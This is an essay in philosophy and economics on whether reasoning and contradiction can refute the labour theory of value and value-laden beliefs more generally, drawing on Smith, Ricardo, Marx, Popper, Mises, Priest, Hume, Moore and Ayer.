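# Whether reasoning can refute the labour theory of value and other value-laden beliefs

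## What the labour theory of value says and what refuting it would mean

The labour theory of value is the claim that the labour socially necessary to produce a good determines its value. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, the British economists Adam Smith and David Ricardo used versions of it to explain the rates at which goods exchange, and Karl Marx built his account of capitalism on it in the 1860s. From the late nineteenth century onward, most economists abandoned it for theories in which buyers' wants help set prices. Some Marxian economists still defend it. It also has a looser following among people who have read none of these writers but think that workers make the wealth and owners live off them.

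A person who holds the theory in that looser way is usually both describing an economy and condemning it. Such a belief is value-laden, meaning that it describes something and also approves or condemns it, or that its holder keeps it partly because of that judgement. People disagree about whether reasoning can refute a value-laden belief as it can refute a wrong belief about the distance to the moon. The labour theory is a good test because it makes quantitative claims.

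### Smith, Ricardo and Marx

Smith used labour in two ways. In *Of the Real and Nominal Price of Commodities*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he measured the value of a good by the labour it can command, meaning the amount of other people's work its owner can get in exchange for it. He wanted a measure that would stay constant over centuries. Silver was unsuitable because the American mines had cut the value of gold and silver in Europe to about a third of its earlier level, whereas he thought a labourer always gives up the same portion of "his ease, his liberty, and his happiness" for an hour of work.

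The next chapter, *Of the Component Parts of the Price of Commodities*, starts instead from the labour embodied in a good. Among hunters with no employers or landlords, Smith wrote, if it takes twice the labour to kill a beaver that it takes to kill a deer, one beaver should exchange for two deer. Here the two measures agree, because the hunter keeps everything he catches. They differ once some people own the capital and the land, because the price must then cover profit and rent as well as wages. In Smith's example, two workshops each employ twenty men at £15 a year, but one uses £700 of coarse materials a year and the other £7,000 of fine ones. If the usual profit is 10 per cent, the first owner expects about £100 a year and the second about £730, though supervising the two shops is nearly the same work. Profit therefore depends on the size of the capital, and embodied labour no longer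 determines the price by itself.

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo rejected labour commanded as the measure of value and kept labour embodied. He argued that the two cannot both measure value, because a worker who becomes twice as productive does not necessarily get twice the pay. He also counted the labour embodied in the inputs. A pair of stockings contains the labour of the cotton grower, spinner, weaver and shopkeeper, plus a share of the labour that went into the ship and the mill, so saving labour at any of these stages makes stockings cheaper.

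Ricardo was frank about where this fails. Rare statues, scarce coins and wines from one small patch of soil sell at prices that have nothing to do with the labour spent on them, so he confined the theory to goods that industry can multiply under competition. But there is trouble inside that territory too. Suppose one employer pays twenty men £1,000 to start a product and, a year later, another £1,000 to finish it. A second employer pays forty men £2,000 and sells after a single year. The labour is the same. With profits at 10 per cent a year, the prices are:

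- first employer: (£1,000 × 1.10 + £1,000) × 1.10 = £2,310
- second employer: £2,000 × 1.10 = £2,200

Ricardo called the extra £110 fair compensation for the wait. He thought effects of this kind were small (a rise in wages could shift the relative prices of goods like these by at most 6 or 7 per cent), and he continued to treat labour as the cause of all large changes in value.

Marx tightened the definition in *The Two Factors of a Commodity*, the opening section of the first volume of *Capital* (1867). A good's labour value is the socially necessary labour time in it, meaning the hours it takes to make with normal skill and effort and current methods, including the labour in its inputs. Skilled work counts as a multiple of simple work. Labour value is distinct from the good's price and from its worth to anybody.

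The labour theory does not imply that a slow carpenter's table is worth more than a quick one's, though people still raise this as an objection. When power-looms came to England, Marx wrote, they probably halved the labour needed to weave a given amount of yarn into cloth. The hand-loom weavers took as long as before, but an hour of their work now counted as only half an hour, and the value of their cloth fell by half. Labour spent on something nobody wants doesn't count at all, so on the theory a man who spends a week digging a hole and filling it in again has created no value. Similarly, Marx says in *Capital Volume One* that if a mill owner uses a gold spindle where a steel one would do, only the labour needed to make a steel spindle counts towards the value of the yarn.

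Marx then had a puzzle to solve. If everything exchanges at its labour value, where does profit come from? His answer was that the worker does not sell labour. The worker sells labour power, the capacity to work for a day, and like any other good labour power has a value, namely the labour needed to produce what the worker lives on. In Marx's example those necessities take six hours to make, and six hours of labour correspond to three shillings, so the daily wage is three shillings. Nothing stops the employer from running a twelve-hour day. The accounts for a cotton spinner look like this:

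| | Six-hour day (10 lb of yarn) | Twelve-hour day (20 lb of yarn) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 10s. | 20s. |
| Wear of the spindle | 2s. | 4s. |
| Wage | 3s. | 3s. |
| Total outlay | 15s. | 27s. |
| Value of the yarn | 15s. | 30s. |
| Left for the employer | 0s. | 3s. |

The spinner adds twelve hours of labour value and gets back goods containing six. The difference is surplus value, which on this account is the source of profit. Marx uses "exploitation" as a technical term for working more hours than are contained in the goods the wage buys. Nobody in the example has cheated, since the cotton, the spindle, the labour power and the yarn all change hands at full value.

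### The rival account

The theory that replaced the labour theory of value starts from marginal utility, the benefit a buyer gets from one more unit of a good, which normally shrinks as the buyer gets more of it. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) combined that idea with the older concern with cost. In his account, the demand price for a given quantity of cloth is the price at which that quantity will find buyers, and it falls as the quantity grows. The supply price is just high enough to make producing that quantity worthwhile. For woollen cloth, it has to cover costs including wool, coal, wear on the machinery, interest, insurance, wages and the earnings of management. Producers make more when the demand price is above the supply price and less when it is below, so the market settles where the two are equal. Marshall compared asking whether utility or cost governs value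 to asking which blade of a pair of scissors cuts the paper, because he thought value depended on both.

Labour is one cost among several in this account. Waiting, the sacrifice people make when they save instead of spending, is also a cost, so Ricardo's awkward £110 is simply a further cost. The two theories overlap a good deal. Marshall accepted that in the long run a good's value tends towards its cost of production, and on either theory the power-loom makes cloth cheaper, so evidence that cloth did get cheaper cannot decide between them. They differ on whether anything besides labour, such as waiting or the strength of demand, independently affects the price.

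### The price claim and the moral claim

The price claim is the part of the labour theory about how labour values govern prices and profits. The moral claim is the conclusion people often draw from it, that profit takes from workers what is rightly theirs.

Marx's spinning example gives an account of where the employer's profit comes from, but its arithmetic includes no moral judgement. Marx wrote that an employer who gets twelve hours of labour for the price of six has had good luck, and that this is "by no means an injury to the seller". That may not be his settled view, since the passage is sarcastic and he ends the calculation with the line from Voltaire's *Candide* about everything being for the best. Either way, accusing the employer of injustice requires a further premise about what people deserve.

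The word "value" makes the missing premise easy to overlook. In the sentence "Workers create all the value, so the value is theirs by right," the first "value" means socially necessary labour time, which on Marx's definitions comes almost trivially from people who labour. The second has to mean something a person can own and be robbed of, such as the yarn or the thirty shillings. Substituting these meanings gives "Workers supply all the labour time, so the yarn is theirs by right," which follows only if whoever supplies the labour time deserves the product. That premise may be true, but it is a claim about what people deserve and can't be read off data on prices or working hours.

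"Exploitation" also shifts between its technical sense and the ordinary sense of wrongly taking advantage of someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marx's theory of profit as "the extraction of surplus value from the exploited proletariat", which a reader can take as accounting or as a moral accusation. Even Smith wrote of the quantity of labour that a good "ought commonly to purchase", though "ought" here seems to mean only what one would expect.

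The moral claim can also stand without the price claim. G. A. Cohen's *The Labour Theory of Value and the Concept of Exploitation* (1979) discusses the relationship between the two ideas and opens with a verse from the union song "Solidarity". Its singers ploughed the prairies and dug the mines, and now they stand starving "'mid the wonders we have made". Their complaint that they do not have the things they made does not depend on what those things sell for.

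### Ways of showing a belief false

The simplest way to refute a factual belief is to observe a counterexample. Old coins sell at auction for prices out of proportion to the labour that went into making them, which refutes the claim that all goods sell in proportion to the labour in them. It does not refute the narrower claim to which Ricardo had retreated, which covers only reproducible goods. Refuting that claim requires data on the prices of goods like cloth and corn. Such a retreat is legitimate as long as the narrower claim still rules something out.

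Deriving a contradiction is another way, and it can work without any data. A contradiction is a statement together with its denial, and a set of beliefs that entails one is inconsistent: its members cannot all be true. Ricardo's two employers supply an example. Take these statements together:

1. Goods exchange exactly in proportion to the labour spent on them.
2. Every employer earns 10 per cent a year on the capital laid out.
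3. Two goods can need the same labour, at the same wages, spread over different lengths of time.

By the first statement the two products have the same price. By the second and third, one costs £2,310 and the other £2,200. So the prices are equal and they are not, and at least one of the statements is false. Logic does not settle which. Ricardo gave up the exactness of the first. Somebody determined to keep it could deny the second and maintain that profit rates differ from trade to trade, and then the dispute goes back to observation. (Whether Marx's own attempt to fit labour values to equal profit rates ends in contradiction is the subject of a long quarrel known as the transformation problem.)

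Exposing a bad inference, which people often count as a third way, does less than the other two. Marx's opening argument in *The Two Factors of a Commodity* shows why. He reasoned that if a quarter of corn exchanges for a certain weight of iron, the two must contain equal amounts of some third thing. He argued that this cannot be a physical property, because physical properties matter only to a good's usefulness, and exchange disregards usefulness. Without usefulness, the goods have "only one common property left", which is that they are products of labour.

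Marx's elimination looks too quick. The goods people exchange are also all scarce, and somebody wants each of them. Marx says a few pages later that a useless thing has no value. He would presumably reply that the particular uses of corn and iron don't matter in exchange. But he also sets aside the particular kinds of labour, such as ploughing and smelting, and keeps labour in general. One could likewise set aside the particular uses and keep usefulness in general.

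If this criticism is right, Marx's argument fails, but the labour theory may still be true. A defender could argue instead from competition that if a beaver traded for three deer, hunters would switch from deer to beaver until the rate returned to two. Or the defender could point to price data. Refuting a belief requires showing that it is false. Showing that one argument for it fails removes only one reason to hold it, and how much that matters depends on what other reasons there are.

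If price data refuted the price claim, the moral claim would lose one of its supporting arguments. People who had no other argument for it ought to hold it less firmly or give it up, but Cohen's singers could keep their words unchanged, because their moral claim doesn't rest on the price claim. Confirming the price claim wouldn't prove the moral one either, since that would still require a premise about what people deserve.

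The question is whether reasoning can refute the labour theory of value as people actually hold it, with the economics and the condemnation together. Some say it can, because anyone who thinks the theory through runs into contradictions, and a contradiction refutes a belief whatever feelings come with it. Others say that value statements differ in kind from factual ones, and that no one can refute them in this way. Many of them are non-cognitivists, who think that value statements express attitudes or prescriptions, whereas cognitivists think that they express beliefs that can be true or false. Still others, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen's three readings of the theory, hold that it mixes description with evaluation, so critics have to say which part they are attacking before anyone can judge whether the attack succeeds.

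## The view that contradictions can refute value-laden beliefs

People who think reasoning can refute the labour theory usually have something like the following argument in mind. It has no standard version, and each author below supports only part of it.

1. The belief has consequences. Anyone who holds it is committed to further statements, whether or not they have noticed.
2. Some of those consequences contradict one another, or contradict known facts.
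3. A good reasoner will find this out.
4. A good reasoner who finds that a belief leads to a contradiction gives the belief up.
5. So a good reasoner cannot keep the belief.

Much of the argument's appeal is that it has no premises about values. Someone may hold the labour theory of value because they are angry with their employer, but their anger doesn't change what the theory entails.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought all criticism worked roughly like this. In "What Is Dialectic?" (1940), reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he wrote that a critic of a theory can only point out a contradiction or simply assert the opposite. The contradiction may lie within the theory, between it and another theory that people have reason to accept, or between it and statements of fact. On this account, the auction price of an old coin and the arithmetic of Ricardo's two employers refute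 a theory in the same way, since each shows that some statements cannot all be true.

### Economics without data

The second premise needs something for the labour theory to contradict. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises thought that economics could supply it without observations. In *The Epistemological Problems of the Sciences of Human Action*, a chapter of his *Human Action* (1949), he argued that history cannot test an economic theory, because many causes operate at once and nobody can rerun events with only one of them changed. He held that economic theorems come from reasoning, like those of logic and mathematics, and are "not subject to verification or falsification on the ground of experience and facts". He compared them with geometry, where the concept of a right-angled triangle already contains Pythagoras's theorem, yet people learn something by proving it. In the same way,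 he thought, the concept of money already contains the quantity theory of money, which says roughly that prices rise when there is more money.

This view starts from the premise that people act, in the sense that they use means to reach a state of affairs they prefer. Mises claimed in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that every theorem of his science can be deduced from this premise, which his followers regard as beyond doubt. According to Polleit, an economist in the same tradition, anyone who denies that people act contradicts himself, presumably because denying something is an action.

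If Mises was right, a good reasoner could refute the price claim without gathering data, by showing that it conflicts with a theorem. One of his footnotes suggests how this might work. The French philosopher Henri Bergson had remarked that people cannot exchange two objects without asking whether they have the same value. Mises took this as proof that Bergson did not know the fundamental theorem of the modern theory of exchange. He doesn't state the theorem there, but it is presumably that each party to a trade prefers what he gets to what he gives up. A baker who sells a loaf for £2 would rather have the £2, and the customer would rather have the loaf. Marx's argument about corn and iron started from the opposite idea, that goods exchanged for each other must contain equal amounts of something. So the labour theory seems to imply that the two sides of a trade are equal in value, which would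 contradict the theorem.

Marx and Mises do not really contradict each other here, because they mean different things by "value". Marx means socially necessary labour time, and Mises means a place in somebody's order of preference. A £2 loaf and the other goods that £2 will buy may contain the same hours of labour even though the baker and the customer rank them in opposite orders. Mises's theorem does damage Marx's argument, since it explains why people trade without assuming that the things they exchange are equal in any respect. But the claim that prices are proportional to labour time could still be true. To refute it, Mises would have to show that people with such preferences cannot end up trading at those prices, and that takes further assumptions about costs and competition.

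Those assumptions have to be checked by observation. Mises says that his theorems hold wherever conditions exactly match the ones they assume, but we would have to study the Lancashire cotton trade to know whether it matched them. Geometry has the same limitation. Pythagoras's theorem follows from Euclid's axioms, but physicists since Einstein have found that space near a massive body does not quite fit those axioms. A defender of the labour theory can therefore accept the deduction behind one of Mises's theorems and deny that it describes real markets. He can also point out that Marx reached his common property of goods by pure reasoning too, so reaching a conclusion that way does not guarantee that it is true.

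Mises would not have accepted the argument's conclusion for a value-laden belief as a whole. In *Theory and History* he held that no standard exists for rejecting an ultimate value judgement as false the way one can reject a factual claim. The final chapter of *Human Action* (1949) applies this to trade unions. He thought economics could show that unions are a poor means of raising wages for everyone who wants to earn them (many economists would dispute that), but that each person must decide whether the union cause matters more than the consequences. His method might therefore refute the price claim, or a belief that abolishing profit would make workers richer, but it would not refute somebody's preference for a world without employers, even a poorer one.

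### Deutsch's link between values and facts

In *How are moral assertions connected with the world of facts?* (2002), written for the website Edge, the physicist David Deutsch argued that morality is not beyond reason. He accepted that nobody can deduce a moral assertion from a factual one, or the reverse, but he thought moral and factual explanations were still connected. To make sense of the world in terms of a given set of values, he argued, a person also has to hold certain factual beliefs.

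Deutsch proposed as a general principle that right values are connected with true factual theories and wrong values with false ones. He presented this as his opinion, without a proof, and did not discuss the labour theory. One of his examples comes from a recording of a dinner party with Osama bin Laden, at which a guest said that Americans had feared a coup d'état during the attacks of 11 September. Deutsch thought this factual mistake bore "the imprint of moral wrongness". He also mentioned creationists, who have trouble understanding the theory of evolution, and the popularity of conspiracy theories among supporters of bad causes. His example in the other direction was Galileo, whose pursuit of factual truth made him question the Church's moral authority.

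The labour theory's false price claim doesn't prove that something is wrong with its condemnation of profit, even given the principle that false theories and wrong values go together. Every wrong value could come with a false theory without every false theory coming with a wrong value. The doctors who bled their fever patients had a false physiology, but they wanted the patients to recover. A poisoner with an excellent knowledge of toxicology is also an awkward case for the principle, because his values are wrong although his theory is true. Deutsch might answer that the poisoner must have false beliefs somewhere, perhaps about why his victims don't matter, and that the principle concerns whole systems of explanation and whether knowledge can grow within them. That is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the link between particular theories and particular values. A false price theory would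 then be a reason to examine its holders' values closely, but it wouldn't show which value was wrong, or whether any was.

The principle also works in both directions, so a socialist who feels certain that profit is unjust could cite that injustice as evidence that the labour theory, or something close to it, is true. To reach the opposite conclusion, a critic must already have shown by other means that the theory is false.

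It would be a mistake to skip that step and argue from the believer's motives. Mises insisted that the motives behind a theory have no bearing on whether it is sound, and that a critic who cries bias still has to find the error. If the labour theory grew out of envy, it could be true all the same. (Marxists have often dismissed Mises's own economics as a defence of the rich, which is no refutation either.)

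A commenter, apparently Alan Forrester himself, takes a more modest position under *Sam Harris, Popper and Morality*, a post on Forrester's blog. The commenter writes that facts can be used to criticise ideas, including moral ones, but never to derive or prove them. Arguments about money often work this way. Suppose a tenant says his landlord deserves no rent because she does nothing for it, and then learns that she spent August mending the roof. If he still thinks she deserves no rent, he needs another reason.

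### What follows from a contradiction

Suppose that a critic does find a contradiction in what a supporter of the labour theory believes. In standard logic the consequences are drastic. Let P be the statement that the products of Ricardo's two employers have the same price. Let Q be any other statement at all; Popper used "Caesar was a traitor". Starting from "P and not P", the derivation takes three lines:

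1. P. (This is half of the contradiction.)
2. P or Q. (An "or" statement is true if at least one side of it is true.)
3. Q. (The other half of the contradiction rules out P, which leaves Q.)

Logicians call this explosion. The same three lines prove that Caesar was not a traitor, so a theory that contains a contradiction entails every statement and its denial. Popper concluded that such a theory conveys no information and is useless as a theory.

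The derivation works just as well if Q is a moral statement. One can derive "profit is theft" from a contradictory theory of prices in three lines, and "profit is not theft" in three more. So if the price claim turned out to contradict itself, it would support both statements equally.

Explosion concerns what statements entail, but people don't believe everything their beliefs entail. A woman with two conflicting opinions about wages doesn't form a view about Caesar as a result. Most people's political opinions probably conflict somewhere, since pollsters can often change the majority answer by rewording the question, yet these people hold down jobs and run households. Explosion gives them a good reason to sort out a conflict once they notice it, but it doesn't show that people with inconsistent beliefs can't think.

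### Which belief to give up

Resolving a conflict between beliefs means giving up at least one of them, but logic does not determine which, as in the case of Ricardo's two employers. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments. According to the particle theory of light, light should travel faster in water than in air, but in 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem argued that the prediction also depended on several other assumptions, so the result showed only that the particle hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions was wrong. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general, arguing that a person can keep any statement if he is willing to change enough of his other beliefs.

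Value-laden beliefs give people even more room for this, because the set can include moral premises as well as factual ones. Imagine a man who believes three things:

- Savers who do no work add no value.
- Whoever adds no value deserves no return.
- His grandmother, who lives on her savings and does no work, deserves her interest.

These cannot all be true. A critic of the labour theory will urge him to drop the first. But he could drop the second and decide that people may deserve things they did not produce, or he could accept a harsher view and drop the third. Either choice would remove the contradiction and let him keep the labour theory. The critic has shown only that the man must give up at least one of these beliefs, which is a weaker conclusion than the fourth premise.

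The three ways out need not be equally sensible. It is usually best to give up whatever had the least support to begin with. Deutsch said in an interview on KERA (2011), a public radio station in Texas, that people make progress in morality and political philosophy, as in science, by seeking explanations that are hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would stop it from explaining what it is meant to explain. Ricardo restricted the theory to goods that industry can multiply because competition cannot bring down the price of a statue when nobody can make another one. By Deutsch's standard, that reason made the restriction respectable. It would be much less respectable to save the exact version of the theory by supposing, with no evidence from the trades themselves, that profit rates differ from trade to trade by whatever amount it takes.

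But some stubbornness is useful. Even Popper, who urged people to give up refuted theories, remarked in a footnote that if people didn't tend to cling to theories, nobody would find out how strong those theories are.

The believer has no such choice when a belief contradicts itself without any other premise, because there is nothing else to blame. Ricardo's example needs other premises, so a critic who wants to refute the labour theory by logic alone has to find a contradiction inside the theory itself. This is why the transformation problem matters.

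### The preface paradox

The fourth premise is also weak because a sensible person can knowingly hold beliefs that cannot all be true. The philosopher David Makinson gave the standard example in 1965. An author has checked every claim in her long history book and believes them all. In the preface she writes that some errors no doubt remain, and she believes this too, because every book of that length has contained errors. But if every claim in the book is true, the preface is wrong, so her beliefs are inconsistent, and she could easily work this out.

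Her position looks even more reasonable when we put numbers on it. Suppose that the book makes 300 claims, that each has a 99 per cent chance of being true, and that errors are independent of one another. The chance that all 300 are true is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. So she ought to be 99 per cent confident of each claim and about 95 per cent confident that at least one is false. It would be arrogant to drop the preface, and if she dropped the claims instead, she would lose about 297 true statements to get rid of about three false ones that she can't identify.

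Some philosophers reply that she doesn't believe the claims outright and only has a high degree of confidence in each. But then the same is true of most of what anybody believes about economics, and even then the fourth premise no longer applies, because it depends on the assumption that a contradiction forces us to give something up.

A contradiction limits confidence much more in a small set of beliefs than in a large one. If three statements contradict one another, at most two of them can be true. Their probabilities can therefore add up to no more than 2, and nobody can reasonably be more than two-thirds confident in each of the three. For the author's 301 statements (the claims and the preface), the limit is 300, which allows an average confidence of 99.7 per cent. A Marxist with several hundred opinions about history and economics might therefore fairly say, as the author does, that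 some are bound to be wrong and that he can't be expected to abandon them all. That defence doesn't work for the man with the grandmother, who can't keep all three of his beliefs at anything like full strength, though he still has to decide which to weaken.

Popper accepted that scientists may keep working with a theory that contains contradictions, and may use makeshift methods to avoid deriving false conclusions from it, as physicists had done in quantum theory. But he worried that people who settle for this have no reason to look for a better theory. The historian hasn't settled for it, since she will presumably correct the mistakes in her book in a second edition if somebody points them out.

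### Contradictions in reality

Some Marxists reply more boldly that contradictions exist in the world, so a true theory of it ought to contain them. The idea comes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels stated it bluntly when he claimed that a moving body is both in a place and not in it at the same moment. Marx often wrote of the contradictions of capitalism. If this reply works, the second premise of the argument can be true without counting against the labour theory.

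Popper wrote "What Is Dialectic?" against this reply. Dialectic, in the sense he discussed, is the doctrine that ideas develop when a thesis provokes an antithesis and a synthesis then replaces both. He thought this described some episodes in the history of ideas fairly well. He also agreed that contradictions have led to progress, but only because people refused to put up with them and looked for something better. Anyone who is content with a contradiction can answer every criticism with "And why not?" Popper called the result a "reinforced dogmatism" and complained that orthodox Marxists accused their critics of failing to understand dialectic instead of answering them. Groisman (2007), in *What is Dialectic?*, objects that the three-step pattern is only one aspect of dialectic as later Marxists understand it. That may well be right, but it doesn't affect the argument from explosion.

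Popper described the refusal to accept contradictions as a decision. This matters for the fourth premise because an argument from contradiction can persuade only someone who minds being inconsistent. Deutsch reports a similar thought from the scientist and writer Jacob Bronowski, that a commitment to finding out the truth also commits a person to values such as integrity and openness to change. The argument therefore relies on the believer already having at least one value, and whether intelligence alone would supply that value is a separate question.

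The philosopher Graham Priest defends the Marxist reply in *Dialectic and Dialetheic* (1989), arguing that Hegel and Marx meant their contradictions literally and that modern logic can accommodate them. He calls a true contradiction a dialetheia. Standard logic makes every statement either true or false, but Priest also lets a statement be both. He keeps the usual rules that "not P" is true if P is false, and that "P or Q" is true if either side is true.

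This is enough to stop explosion. Let P be both true and false, and let Q be simply false. Then "P or Q" is true because P is true, and "Not P" is also true because P is false. The third line of the derivation goes from these two statements to Q, which is false. This step is invalid in Priest's logic because it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so a contradiction about the price of cloth would imply nothing about Caesar.

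Popper knew that such logics were possible. He had examined one and found it too weak to be useful, because it lacked even the rule that leads from "if P then Q" and P to Q. Priest's basic system also lacks this rule if "if P then Q" means only "not P or Q", since P can be both true and false while Q is false. Priest answers the general worry that such logics are too weak by saying that standard logic remains correct wherever the situation is consistent, so people can still use it for most purposes. But they then need some way to tell which situations are consistent. Priest says that dialecticians have traditionally expected contradictions only where things change, but much of an economy changes, so they could still expect contradictions in much of it.

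Priest's best example from Marx is the wage labourer. By law the worker is free to sell his labour power or keep it, but in practice he must sell it or go hungry, so he is not free. The obvious response is that he is free in one respect and unfree in another, which is no more contradictory than being tall for a jockey and short for a policeman. Priest agrees that many supposed contradictions dissolve like this, but he denies that freedom can always be divided so neatly into separate respects. People use several tests for whether a choice is free, the tests can disagree, and he thinks the only accurate description may then be that the worker is both free and not free. He compares temperature, which scientists can also test for in several ways that need not agree. But the comparison seems to count against him. When two thermometers give different readings for the same furnace, engineers suspect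 a faulty thermometer or ask what exactly each one measures, rather than recording that the furnace both is and is not at 700°C.

Even if Priest is right about the wage labourer, this does little to protect the labour theory. He notes that Marx criticised Adam Smith for contradicting himself within a few lines, and explains that a dialectician can consistently do this because true contradictions are not to be expected in every subject. Each proposed contradiction therefore needs its own defence. £2,200 would not buy the dearer product, but to defend the exact version of the price claim this way, someone would have to maintain that £2,310 and £2,200 are both equal and unequal, which Priest does not propose.

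Many Marxists have used "contradiction" in a simpler sense, to mean a conflict between forces or interests. The British Marxist Maurice Cornforth, whom Priest quotes and disagrees with, cited as a real contradiction the tendency of modern production to become social while its products remain in private hands. A mill owner, for example, wants to pay his own workers as little as possible, but he also wants everyone else's workers to earn enough to buy his cloth. If every owner thinks this way, a slump may follow. Priest argues that this reading waters Marx down, and he may be right about what Marx meant. But the reading makes good sense of much of what Marxists say about capitalism, and it needs no new logic. Popper objected only to the vocabulary, since he thought "conflict" a less misleading word.

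On this reading, however, the contradictions of capitalism do not excuse a contradiction in the theory of it. The sentence "The owner wants low wages in his own mill and high wages in all the others" is consistent. If an economist describing the mill claims that two prices are equal and also that they differ, the description is mistaken, however bitter the conflict between the owner and the workers.

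## The view that value statements differ in kind from factual ones

Someone who holds this view can accept that contradictions refute theories of price, but denies that any such refutation also refutes the condemnation of profit. Philosophers have given several reasons for this position since the eighteenth century, some of which leave a much larger role for reasoning than others.

### Hume on reason and feeling

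In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant can use arithmetic to work out how much he owes, but the total matters to him only because he wants to pay the debt. Wants and feelings, which Hume called passions, don't represent anything. Being angry is a state, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, and such a state cannot be true or false.

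Hume allowed that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases. A man may fear something that does not exist, or he may choose means that won't get him what he wants. In both cases the mistake lies in a belief, and the passion goes when he corrects it. If he wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, he stops wanting it when he learns that it tastes foul. Hume thought reason had nothing to correct where there was no false belief, so a man who would sooner see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched was making no mistake in reasoning. On this account, a spinner who is angry because she thinks her employer has falsified her hours may calm down when she sees the records. But if she is angry that he makes three shillings a day from her work, and he does, she has no false belief for the records to correct.

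In *Moral Distinctions Not Derived from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume extended the argument to morality. He argued that moral opinions do not come from reasoning alone, because they move people to act and reasoning alone cannot. He thought the only way to resist this conclusion was to argue that reasoning alone can move people to act, and many of his critics have done so. They think that believing an act is wrong can itself give a person some motive to avoid it.

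Hume also argued from an example. An oak drops a seed, and the sapling grows until it overtops and kills the parent tree. The relation between the two trees is the same as between a murdered parent and the child who did it, yet nobody blames the sapling. So wrongness cannot be a relation that reasoning discovers, or it would be there in the trees as well. (The obvious answer is that the child meant to kill. Hume replied that the child's will only causes the relation and doesn't change it. That seems weak, since intending someone's death is also a relation to that person, and one in which no tree stands.)

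Hume observed that writers on morals begin with statements about what is the case and pass without warning to statements about what ought to be. He asked them to explain the step. Later philosophers turned his request into the principle that purely factual premises never entail an "ought". On this principle, the fact that a spinner works twelve hours and gets back goods that took six hours to make doesn't entail that the owner ought to hand over the difference.

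The principle needs some care. The philosopher Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that "Mills make profits" entails "Either mills make profits or profit ought to be abolished", by the same rule for "or" that produced Popper's conclusion about Caesar. But the inference would be just as valid with any other statement in place of "profit ought to be abolished", so it gives nobody a reason to abolish profit.

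Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", carefully stated, shows that a moral conclusion needs a moral premise. It doesn't show whether that premise is true, false or neither. Similarly, premises that never mention Manchester don't entail anything interesting about Manchester, but there are still facts about Manchester.

### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore thought that a value statement could be true. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that goodness is a simple property, which nobody can define in other terms, and is distinct from every property that science studies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he accused the hedonist Jeremy Bentham and the evolutionary thinker Herbert Spencer, among others, of missing this, and called their mistake the naturalistic fallacy.

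Moore's main argument concerns questions such as "This is pleasant, but is it good?" If "good" meant "pleasant", this would be a silly question, like "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" But a person can understand both words perfectly and still wonder about the answer. Moore thought the same was true of any other definition of this kind, so none of them could be right.

The same test applies to injustice. Someone can accept that a spinner works more hours than it takes to make the goods her wage buys, and still sensibly ask whether that is unjust. So "unjust" does not mean the same as "exploitative" in Marx's technical sense, and a Marxist cannot win the moral argument by definition. Nor can a critic, because someone can also accept that she agreed to the wage and still sensibly ask whether it is just.

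However, Moore's argument shows less than he thought. Before chemists discovered that water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, people could sensibly ask whether it was. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Some philosophers have hoped for a similar discovery about goodness. But chemists who disagreed about water had experiments whose results they would all accept, while nobody has yet described an experiment that a Marxist and a mill owner would both accept as a test of whether profit is unjust.

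Moore did not think this made value statements a matter of taste. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article classes him as a realist, someone who holds that there are moral facts. For him, a person who calls something good may be wrong.

### Ayer, Stevenson and Hare

A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), used Moore's test but drew a different conclusion. He agreed that "good" does not mean "pleasant" or "generally approved", because a speaker can say without contradiction that some pleasant things are bad. But he held that a statement has factual meaning only if observation can bear on it, and he could see no observation that would settle a conflict between two people's moral intuitions. He concluded that moral words name no property at all. Someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states that you stole the money and expresses disapproval, as a tone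 of horror would. "Stealing money is wrong", which mentions no particular theft, states no fact. It works like "Stealing money!!" and is neither true nor false.

This is emotivism, an early form of non-cognitivism. It is easy to confuse with the theory that moral statements report the speaker's feelings. If that theory were right, "Tolerance is a virtue" would be false whenever the speaker disliked tolerance. Ayer held instead that the sentence expresses a feeling without reporting one, as a man can show that he is bored without saying so. *Ayer's Ethical Theory* (2010) describes his chapter as clearly influenced by Hume though inconsistent with him. One inconsistency may be that Hume seems closer to the reporting theory, since he wrote that to call an action vicious is to mean only that you have a feeling of blame towards it.

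Moore objected to the reporting theory because people plainly do disagree about values. If one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, and each is only reporting his own feelings, both reports can be true and the two are not disagreeing. Ayer admitted that the objection applied to his own theory too, and answered that people never really argue about values. In Ayer's account, a man trying to change his neighbour's moral opinion argues about somebody's motives or about what an action will lead to, hoping that the neighbour will feel as he does once he has the facts right. If the neighbour accepts every fact and still feels differently, the man gives up and says that his neighbour has no moral sense. Ayer challenged his readers to invent an argument about values that did not reduce to a question of logic or of fact.

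His general rule about meaning has lost support. It is not true by definition, and it is hard to think of an observation that would support it, so it seems to fail its own test. But a person can be an emotivist without accepting the rule. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson based his emotivism much more on how people argue about morality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. A couple who think their anniversary falls in different months disagree in belief, because they cannot both be right. If they want to dine together, but one wants music and the other wants quiet, they disagree in attitude, because they cannot both have what they want. This distinction accounts for the argument over thrift better than Ayer did. The two men really do disagree, because one is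 for thrift and the other against it, even if neither has said anything true or false.

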